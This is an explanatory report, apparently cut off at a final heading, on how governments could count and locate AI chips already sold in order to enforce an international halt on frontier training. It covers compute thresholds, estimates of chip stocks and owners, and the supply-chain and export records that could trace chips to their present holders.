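# Counting AI chips already sold: whether governments could find them after deciding to halt AI development

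## What has to be counted, and how complete the count must be

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are the best-known examples. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models need thousands of these chips working together, and only a handful of companies can make them, so people who want governments to be able to stop AI development usually start with the chips. To enforce a halt to frontier training, a government or group of governments would need to know where the chips are. Manufacturers have already sold millions of them, and no government keeps a full register of who holds them. If officials began looking only after ordering a halt, whether they could find the chips would depend first on what they had to count and how many they could miss and still enforce the halt.

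The most detailed plan for such a count is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation whose staff expect AI far more capable than humans to lead to human extinction unless governments prevent its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and brings nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. The paper presents its numbers as best guesses, but they can be used to work out what a missing chip could do.

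### Chips, servers and clusters

A single chip is of little use for training a large model. Server makers commonly mount H100s eight to a machine, and operators wire the machines together so that hundreds or thousands of chips can work on one task. A set of chips networked this way is called a cluster. Some products are sold as clusters, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384.

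Nobody has a clean definition of which processors belong in the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the criteria of US export controls, which are a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Officials had to revise those criteria after the first version proved hard to keep current as the market changed. The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem by adding up the computing power of chips kept together. A room full of gaming cards would count if their combined power were high enough and their owner could set them up for AI work. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

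Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

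The treaty draft defines the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also accepts a score called Total Processing Performance, which is that speed multiplied by the number of bits, or 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H100 gets the same score in 8-bit work, because it runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the scores can differ for newer chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov puts Nvidia's Rubin chip at 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit work. If so, a warehouse of Rubins would hold 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method as by a plain 16-bit comparison. Governments would have to agree on one method before comparing their lists. They would also need the model and quantity of the chips at each site, because inspectors would be counting physical chips rather than H100-equivalents.

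Measuring only computing speed leaves out other things that matter in training, most importantly memory. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than speed, but they set a separate cap on it for unmonitored sets of chips.

### Owner, location and user

An inventory can record who owns a chip, where it is, and who uses it. The owner and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has relied mainly on chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on chips owned by Amazon and Google. An American company may also keep its chips in another country. Ownership can be unclear, since some data centres belong to joint ventures or to investment vehicles set up for one project.

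Public information about AI chips is best on who owns them. Epoch AI estimates ownership from company accounts and analysts' reports, but that database does not cover location. Even the ownership figures include some chips before they reach their final owners, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that has not yet shipped the servers.

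Location matters most for a halt. Officials must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025). The MIRI draft therefore requires each state to provide a register listing the location, type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It does not require the owner's name. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre operators register ownership as well as location, and update the entry when a chip changes owner.

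Ownership is still useful as a lead. A sales ledger gives investigators a name and address to start from, and shows whether a thousand missing chips went to one buyer or to a thousand. Checking how the chips are used comes last, after investigators have found the site, because confirming that a cluster is serving an existing model to customers rather than training a new one currently requires inspectors or instruments there. Secure controls inside the chip might one day let a regulator govern it without knowing where it is, but Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such controls were at least two years away.

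An inventory of buildings would be simpler to compile than a count of chips, but much less useful. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and note that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large site would spend most of their time looking at ordinary servers, some of them running classified government networks, and would still have to check whether AI chips were present.

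### Finding chips at home, and convincing other states

The inventory has two purposes, which require different kinds of evidence. A state must find the chips on its own territory, and other states must then confirm that it found them all and hid none.

Within its own borders, a government can legally order every holder of a cluster to report it, demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who install data centres, and send the police when answers are inconsistent. It still has to deal with companies that overlook some machines, owners who resent the order, and smugglers. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying people to hand over their chips or house them in a monitored facility. They expect this to work best for small clusters, which are the hardest to find in other ways.

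Foreign governments worry instead that the state that ran the search may itself be hiding chips. Sales records and police reports come from that state, so foreign governments would trust them less. The MIRI paper rates electricity monitoring and whistleblower reports as more valuable to foreign governments than to domestic police, who have better tools. It rates interviews as less valuable to foreign governments, because their inspectors can expect to conduct only a few, as spot checks. Undercover chip sales, which the paper recommends to domestic police, are not an option for foreign governments because few states would accept a foreign sting operation on their soil.

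How complete a count must be depends on who relies on it. A state's declaration can be correct, in that every chip on it is where the state says, and still be incomplete. For a ministry that trusts its own officials, a few hundred unexplained chips are probably a bookkeeping problem. A rival may suspect that the same chips are part of a larger secret programme. Scher and Thiergart take the rival's view and assume an opponent prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

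### What a missing cluster could do

How many chips a count may miss depends on how long they would take to reach a given computing limit, which is the limit divided by the cluster's speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the hidden operator trains in 8-bit arithmetic and keeps the chips busy at half their peak rate, which they call "realistic but optimistic". At that rate, an H100 delivers just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them deliver about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

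| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
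| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 320 years | 3,200 years |

The columns for 10²² and 10²⁴ follow the MIRI draft, and the other two extend them at the same rate. The times are all for a single run that succeeds on the first try. An operator who loses half the remaining capacity to faults and idle chips needs twice as long, and one who has to experiment before the main run needs longer still.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance and train under inspection. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. The ban starts slightly below the best open models of 2025. The draft gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It sets the limit low partly because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

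A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a natural alternative because lawmakers have used that number to pick out frontier models, now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to backslashN, the pseudonymous author of the LessWrong thread, Anthropic has confirmed that the total covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

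So a halt with its limit at 10²⁶ would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models, and ten thousand hidden chips could have produced any one of them in less than four months. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models and said the company had been proposing 10²⁵ for large developers since June. That threshold would decide which companies are regulated, a milder measure than a ban. But each tenfold cut in a halt's limit means that a tenth as many missing chips are enough to break it.

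### How large a gap is tolerable

At the MIRI draft's rate, one H100-equivalent performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. Breaking a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a year would therefore take about 3,200 chips, a limit of 10²⁵ about 320, and a limit of 10²⁴ about 32.

Out of a million chips sold, 3,200 is about a third of one per cent, and 32 is about three in a hundred thousand. Stock-keeping that missed no more than one item in three hundred would be respectable in most industries, but would barely meet the loosest of these standards. As the total grows, the permitted error shrinks as a percentage, because the number of chips that can do harm stays the same. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock, in reply to the common objection that new production will soon dwarf the chips already sold and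 so make them unimportant.

The one-year period is arbitrary, since the halt MIRI proposes could last decades if necessary. A hidden cluster that runs for ten years needs only a tenth as many chips as one that runs for a year, provided the hardware survives and nobody finds it. Another way to set the target is to use the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart suggest. A state with 100,000 chips and no inspectors could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. To stretch that to more than three years, inspectors would have to leave it fewer than 1,000 hidden chips, or 1% of its stock.

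All of these figures assume that one operator controls the missing chips. Suppose instead that 3,200 missing chips are spread across 400 eight-chip servers, each with an unrelated owner. Each owner would need four years to reach 10²⁴ and four centuries to reach 10²⁶. If one organisation held the same chips in one building, it would pass 10²⁴ in under four days. Investigators therefore learn little from the total number of missing chips until they have some idea of who holds them, and scattered chips remain a risk as long as somebody could buy them up.

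The chips could also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and links them over long-distance networks. They suppose, for illustration, that this might cost 30 per cent more than a single site, which would hardly deter a government determined to cheat. One site alone would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, while all 20 together would need about two weeks, even if the 30 per cent penalty came entirely as slower training. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own fast network and with no need to hide. If the technique keeps improving, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

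### The sixteen-chip line

The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any "covered chip cluster" rather than registration of every chip. A covered chip cluster is a set of chips with more computing power, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in an office would not require monitoring because they match the threshold without exceeding it. A third server in the same building would make all 24 chips subject to monitoring.

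Sixteen is a compromise between what would be safe and what inspectors could manage. In the table above, 16 chips need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, long enough to discourage most people from trying, and about a week to reach 10²², the level at which the draft begins to require approval. The limit would affect few ordinary people. Sixteen H100s sold for around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many, and keeping a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. A lower limit would be safer in theory but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become "quite difficult". Sixteen is well below that, and their schedule allows two years for finding the smallest clusters.

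The 16-chip line offers weaker protection against further training of existing models. Many capable models are free to download, and by the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. A hidden operator could train one of these further. The draft bans such training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main limit, which 16 chips working at the assumed rate would reach in about 73 days. The two-year figure that supports the choice of 16 does not apply here, so a government worried about further training would want a lower line.

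Under the draft, the line may have to move, perhaps to eight chips. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If research continued at that rate, about five chips could do within a year what 16 do now, which is one reason the draft proposes restricting research as well. For chips below the line, states would only have to make reasonable efforts to watch sales and notice when somebody is assembling a new cluster. A complete count, as the draft defines it, therefore covers every cluster above 16 chips but leaves out an unknown number of loose chips.

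Opinions differ on whether governments could meet such a standard. Scher and colleagues think that, given the political will, governments could verifiably bring the majority of chips under monitoring, and register most of them quickly, because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips. That is a good argument for a fast start, but a majority falls far short of a count that can miss only a few thousand chips, or a few dozen. Scher and Thiergart are more guarded. They think strong laws and the small number of manufacturers could help to locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips, but they would much rather follow each chip from the factory onwards. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon, because delay will make it harder. All three papers come from MIRI, and Aaron Scher is an author of every one, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than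 it looks. The doubts come from a discussion thread. backslashN takes Anthropic's figures as "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power, since unmonitored chips may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if they are not already. Another participant infers that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities need, and guesses that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0, which Anthropic released in 2026, would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods. If that guess is right, a secret project would need thousands of chips to match it within a year, and governments can concentrate their search on clusters of that size. If dangerous models need only a hundredth as much computing power, a few dozen chips would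 be enough.

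## Working out how many chips exist

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is complete only if they have an independent figure for how many chips there should be. They would take the number ever made, subtract the chips declared and the chips scrapped, and look for the rest. Chip companies rarely publish how many they have made, so the best public totals are estimates by Epoch AI.

### Revenue divided by price

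Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and outsiders can learn more from its accounts than from those of other suppliers. Epoch AI's model starts with the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports for "compute", which is its data centre business excluding networking equipment. That revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. The model subtracts the few per cent that comes from software and cloud rental.

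The next step is to split the revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they present results. Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the next quarter.

Dividing the revenue from each type of chip by its price then gives the number of chips. At about $37,000 each, $11 billion buys roughly 300,000 Blackwells. Price is the least certain input, because Nvidia has no public price list and large customers negotiate. Reported H100 prices in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and some included part of the cost of the server. Nvidia also sells some chips inside finished servers, so part of its revenue pays for other components. The model therefore uses a range for each price. For the most common early Blackwell product,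 the range is $33,000 to $42,000, so the same $11 billion would mean between about 260,000 and 330,000 chips. The model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random to get a median and a 90 per cent interval.

Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October, excluding sales to China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's slide listed the Blackwells as 6 million because Nvidia had begun counting the two pieces of silicon in each one separately, so a government that demanded a chip count without defining "chip" could be wrong by a factor of two.

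The Hopper figure is not a clean test of the method. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) fixed a bug in its Nvidia code and found that the model then produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. It raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to about where it had been. The 15 per cent shortfall on Blackwell is probably a better guide to how large the method's error can be, even for a well-documented product. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the shortfall of 460,000 chips equals more than a million H100-equivalents.

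### Chips that their designers keep

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres and rent out time on them, so there are few outside sales to count. But Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, an American chip company that handles the physical design and orders the chips from the factory, and Broadcom's accounts are public. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and related hardware in 2025. About 65 per cent of that came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the custom-processor revenue to Google.

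The model has to estimate the price of a TPU from the cost of making it. Silicon, memory, packaging and assembly for a TPUv7 cost between $4,600 and $5,500. If Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 60 per cent, the price is the cost divided by 0.4, or around $12,000. The last input is the mix of TPU versions made in each quarter, which the model bases heavily on conversations with industry experts. When Epoch AI revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 per cent, but their estimated combined computing power rose by 36 per cent.

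Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to count from outside because no supplier's accounts isolate them in the same way. Epoch AI first used satellite images and company statements to estimate how many Trainium2 chips were in two large campuses built for Anthropic, then scaled up using a guess at the campuses' share of the total, arriving at 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said in its quarterly results that it had 1.4 million, which lowered the estimate by more than a million chips, or over 700,000 H100-equivalents.

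Other companies have also begun to buy these in-house chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the first gigawatt of them, planned for 2026, would be about 600,000 chips. Those deliveries were increasing by September 2026, as were deliveries of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Investigators therefore cannot assume that Google has every TPU from 2026 onwards.

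### The size of the stock and how fast it grows

By the end of 2025, the designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them that year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives a figure of about 20 million, but for physical chips from the five largest designers. The two figures match by coincidence, since each Blackwell counts as more than one H100 and some of Google's cheaper TPUs count as about a fifth of one.

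Neither figure is exact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that holds the estimates, gives most entries a 90 per cent interval whose upper bound is about twice the lower. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. It omits smaller product lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these omissions make up less than 10 per cent of world AI computing power, partly because a bigger rival would have attracted more notice. That reasoning is sensible for market research, but 10 per cent would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. The database also leaves out gaming cards, which the MIRI draft can cover.

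Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year covers the period since 2022, which includes the faster growth of 2023. Epoch AI's page describes the earlier figure as growth in total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend line to quarterly sales.

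The stock of chips grows at a different rate from sales, depending on how large the year's sales are compared with everything sold before. According to Epoch AI, new computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the stock tripled. Even if sales had stayed at their 2025 level for another year, the stock would have grown by at least half.

Sales kept growing in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will reach roughly 45 to 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The lower figure assumes that 10 million were added in 2025, and the higher one assumes 13 million, the number implied if the stock tripled that year.

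Fast growth means there are more chips to find, but also that more of the stock is new. After a year in which the stock's computing power tripled, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. The paperwork for those chips is recent, and most have had little time to pass through several owners.

### Who owns it

Five American companies often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government could get a first account of most of the stock by writing to these five companies.

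Each company's share also has to be inferred. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta for 13 per cent, Amazon and Google for 9 per cent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 per cent.

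Big buyers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their revenue share must be multiplied by (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) to get their share of the chips. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, they have 3 to 6 per cent more chips than their spending suggests. Together the five own around 60 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Their share of the world total is higher because Google and Amazon also have chips they designed themselves.

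Outside the five, the best-documented owners are CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Elon Musk's xAI. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents and xAI had about 550,000. CoreWeave has disclosed its chip count and electrical capacity in investor filings. The xAI estimate is based on the capacity of two data centres near Memphis.

The next category, "Other", has no list of owners. It holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Most of it may belong to smaller cloud companies, which number at least in the dozens. Another part belongs to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that national governments promote and companies usually own. These projects produced 15 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many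 of their owners are small cloud companies, so the two groups overlap by an unknown amount. Tesla, which says it has 120,000 H100-equivalents, is one of the few identified owners in the category. Most smuggled chips also seem to have passed through smaller cloud companies and server assemblers in Asia.

"Other" is what remains after subtracting the known owners' chips from the total, so a counting error elsewhere can end up there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced the ownership database, and nine days later, on 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The database was counting them twice, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, and would have led officials who relied on it to search for chips that did not exist.

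The fix brought the ownership total back into line with the separate sales database. Governments would also have good reason to keep two counts, one from chip makers and one from chip holders, and to investigate whenever the two differ. Public data on holders is still limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks individual sites, covered an estimated 44 per cent of world AI computing power in September 2026.

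### What a government could demand

Most of this estimation is needed because outsiders cannot see the companies' sales records. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom are all American, so after ordering a halt the US government could require them to report the model, serial number, shipping date and recipient of every chip. Officials would then not need to infer prices or the mix of models. They could also detect double counting, as in the Oracle case, because the same serial number would appear twice.

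Designers' records would not be enough, because many of Nvidia's chips go to server assemblers first. In its annual report, quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia describes its revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation based upon multiple factors". Server makers would have to supply records of which chips went into each machine and where the machine went. National customs data can also help trace the chips. Officials would also need to count unsold chips. The ownership figures leave out Nvidia's inventory, which stood at $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of a quarter's sales.

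A designer could lose or falsify its records, so inspectors would want figures from companies further up the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes the silicon for nearly every AI chip designed outside China and joins it to the memory in a finished package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of it, so 100,000 H200s need about 14 million gigabytes. If the memory makers delivered enough for 120,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference. Faulty parts and unused stock will account for some of it, so component records show the maximum number of chips that could have been made, but they cannot give an exact count unless the factories also recorded what they threw away.

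Amazon's Trainium chips provide some evidence that this kind of check works. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. The forecast fits Amazon's later disclosure well, according to Epoch AI, whereas the estimate from satellite images was 80 per cent too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public database of the silicon, memory and packaging that the leading designers use. The database builds on the sales estimates, so the suppliers' own delivery records would be a stronger check. Getting those records would require cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea.

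### Chinese chips

Foreign governments would have much less information about chips designed in China. Huawei's Ascend series is the largest family, and outside estimates of its 2025 output differ fourfold. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, and estimates the total at about 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. It has no revenue model for Huawei and bases its estimate on other analysts' numbers.

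Huawei relied on silicon from TSMC and on imported memory for its older Ascend chips until the United States tightened its export rules, so foreign suppliers' records could put an upper limit on estimates of how many chips it made from those parts. Only Chinese factories can document the chips built from Chinese silicon and memory. Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, publishes some production figures. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, which is more detail than Nvidia regularly discloses. Those totals include small chips that are not AI accelerators. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

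### Scrapped and broken chips

Epoch AI's totals include chips that have failed or gone out of use. This has little effect on measured growth, because old chips are a small share of the total. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023. If all of them had been scrapped, the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 8 per cent lower.

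Old chips are a bigger problem for an inventory. The same table includes about 900,000 A100s, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, sold since the start of 2022. Together they have about as much computing power as 280,000 H100s. Nvidia had been shipping A100s since 2020, so the total sold is higher. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so some A100s are in landfill, some are still running and others are on their second or third owner.

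Owners can meet the MIRI draft's requirement for certified destruction from the day of the halt, but for a chip scrapped in 2024, the best available proof may be an accountant's write-off or a recycler's receipt, neither of which has to include a serial number. Officials would have to decide how much of this paperwork to accept. Accepting all of it would let owners easily hide chips with false scrap records, but rejecting it all could leave hundreds of thousands of scrapped chips permanently listed as missing.

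## Tracing chips from the maker to their present holder

Nearly every AI chip was sold with an invoice and a delivery address, so sales records are the quickest way to turn a production total into a list of holders. Chips sold to hyperscalers often stay at the first delivery address. Other buyers are harder to trace because the designer may never have dealt with them. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the usual route in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale.

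### Following one server

Suppose a small cloud company in Malaysia bought a server with eight H100s in 2024. Nvidia designed the chips, a Taiwanese company built the server around them, a distributor in Singapore bought the server, and a Malaysian reseller made the final sale. The table lists the records these firms would normally have, though practice varies, especially on serial numbers.

| Step | Main records | Who has them | Serial numbers | How a government could get them |
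|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Order, invoice, shipping list | Both firms | Usually one per chip | US order to Nvidia |
| Server maker to distributor | Build record, invoice, customs entries | Server maker, distributor, customs offices | Chips and server in the build record; normally none in customs entries | Order or request from Taiwan; requests to customs offices |
| Distributor to reseller | Invoice, delivery note, customs entries | Both firms, customs offices | Often the server's only | Orders from Singapore or Malaysia |
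| Reseller to user | Invoice, warranty registration, loan or lease | Reseller, user, server maker, lender | Often the server's only | Order from Malaysia |
| In use | Asset register, management software | User | Chips and server, if the software lists them | Declaration, then inspection |

The server maker's build record is the most useful of these because it ties eight chip numbers to one machine. Later sellers mostly deal in whole machines and have little reason to look inside. If a refurbisher takes the server apart and sells the chips separately, investigators who trace the server's number will find a case without the chips.

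Washington could order Nvidia to hand over its files, but it would need other governments' help to get most of the other records, and it has ways to press them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, issued a new rule on AI chips. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that the department will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure cannot recover the files of a distributor that has closed, or of a shell company that existed for a single purchase. Even a large buyer can be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, points to the opaque ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025.

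Small losses at each sale add up. If investigators can match 95 per cent of chips at each of four sales, they can follow 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, to the user. They would lose track of about 185,000 chips out of a million. To lose no more than 3,200, the number that could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, they would have to match all but about one chip in 1,250 at each sale. Many of the lost chips would be found once their holders declared them, so the gaps matter most where holders have a reason not to declare them.

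Lenders' records can fill some of the gaps, because companies often lease servers or borrow against them, and the lender wants a list of what it is financing. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a blog post that draws on a Reuters investigation, describes Chinese financing records that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules. Much of the equipment was at one data centre complex in Shanghai. The records do not identify the processors, so an inspector could use them to find the building but not to count the chips inside.

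### How long the records last

Part 762 of the US Export Administration Regulations has long required firms to keep records of an export for five years. The five years run from the export, the latest re-export or diversion the firm knows about, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last.

After a halt in December 2026, officials might therefore find that firms had lawfully discarded most of their records of chips exported before December 2021. That period includes roughly the first year and a half of A100 shipments. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so firms could start discarding H100 records in late 2027. The early A100s add little to today's computing power, but their owners are the most likely to need an old invoice to prove where a chip went.

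The November 2026 rule also amends Part 762, but no amendment can recover records that a firm has already destroyed. The five-year duty to keep records also doesn't cover sales between two companies in the United States, where record-keeping depends on tax law and the firms' own habits. On the first day of a halt, a government could prevent further losses by ordering every firm in the chain to preserve the records it still has.

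### What export records cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and end-use checks abroad, according to Tavenner's interview. These methods are designed to catch violations of export law, and none of them provides a register of chips.

An export licence is the most detailed of these documents. The application names the buyer, the product, the quantity and the intended use. But companies need licences only for certain chips and destinations, and they may never use the licences they get. Records released by a committee of the US House of Representatives show that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Crawford points out that no public account shows how many arrived. Some licence conditions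 have little to do with location. For example, the Washington think tank IFP notes that companies applying to sell H200s to China must certify that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.

Customs entries record goods that crossed a border, along with the shipper, the recipient, the value and a product code, but the codes are too broad for counting AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a page of trade statistics, uses code 854231 as a proxy for AI chips and 847180 as a proxy for servers. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers of every kind. Countries imported $304 billion of them in 2023, nearly eight times Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly the same period, and part of that revenue was for chips that crossed borders inside servers, under a different code. World Trade Atlas, another trade data site, warns that such codes cannot separate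 AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

The individual entries behind the totals can be much more informative, because some shippers write the model name in the description. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, searched export data and identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, enough to buy perhaps a few dozen chips. So a customs search can find quantities as small as the 32 chips that could break the MIRI draft's limit within a year, provided the shipper described the goods honestly. C4ADS searched six months of government records in a similar way, counted only chips named explicitly in them, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips".

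End-use checks are the only one of these methods in which an official sees the hardware in person. An officer visits the buyer and confirms that the goods are at the location given on the licence or invoice. Each check covers one shipment on one day. BIS also has to choose which shipments to check, and it polices many kinds of goods besides chips.

Export records don't cover domestic sales. If a data centre in Texas sells a thousand H100s to a company in Ohio, nobody files an export document. US export rules can apply to a sale between two companies in the same foreign country (an "in-country transfer"), but they require a licence only for some countries and uses. Where no licence is required, a chip can change owners several times within Germany or Japan without the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hearing of it.

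### Which countries the chips went to

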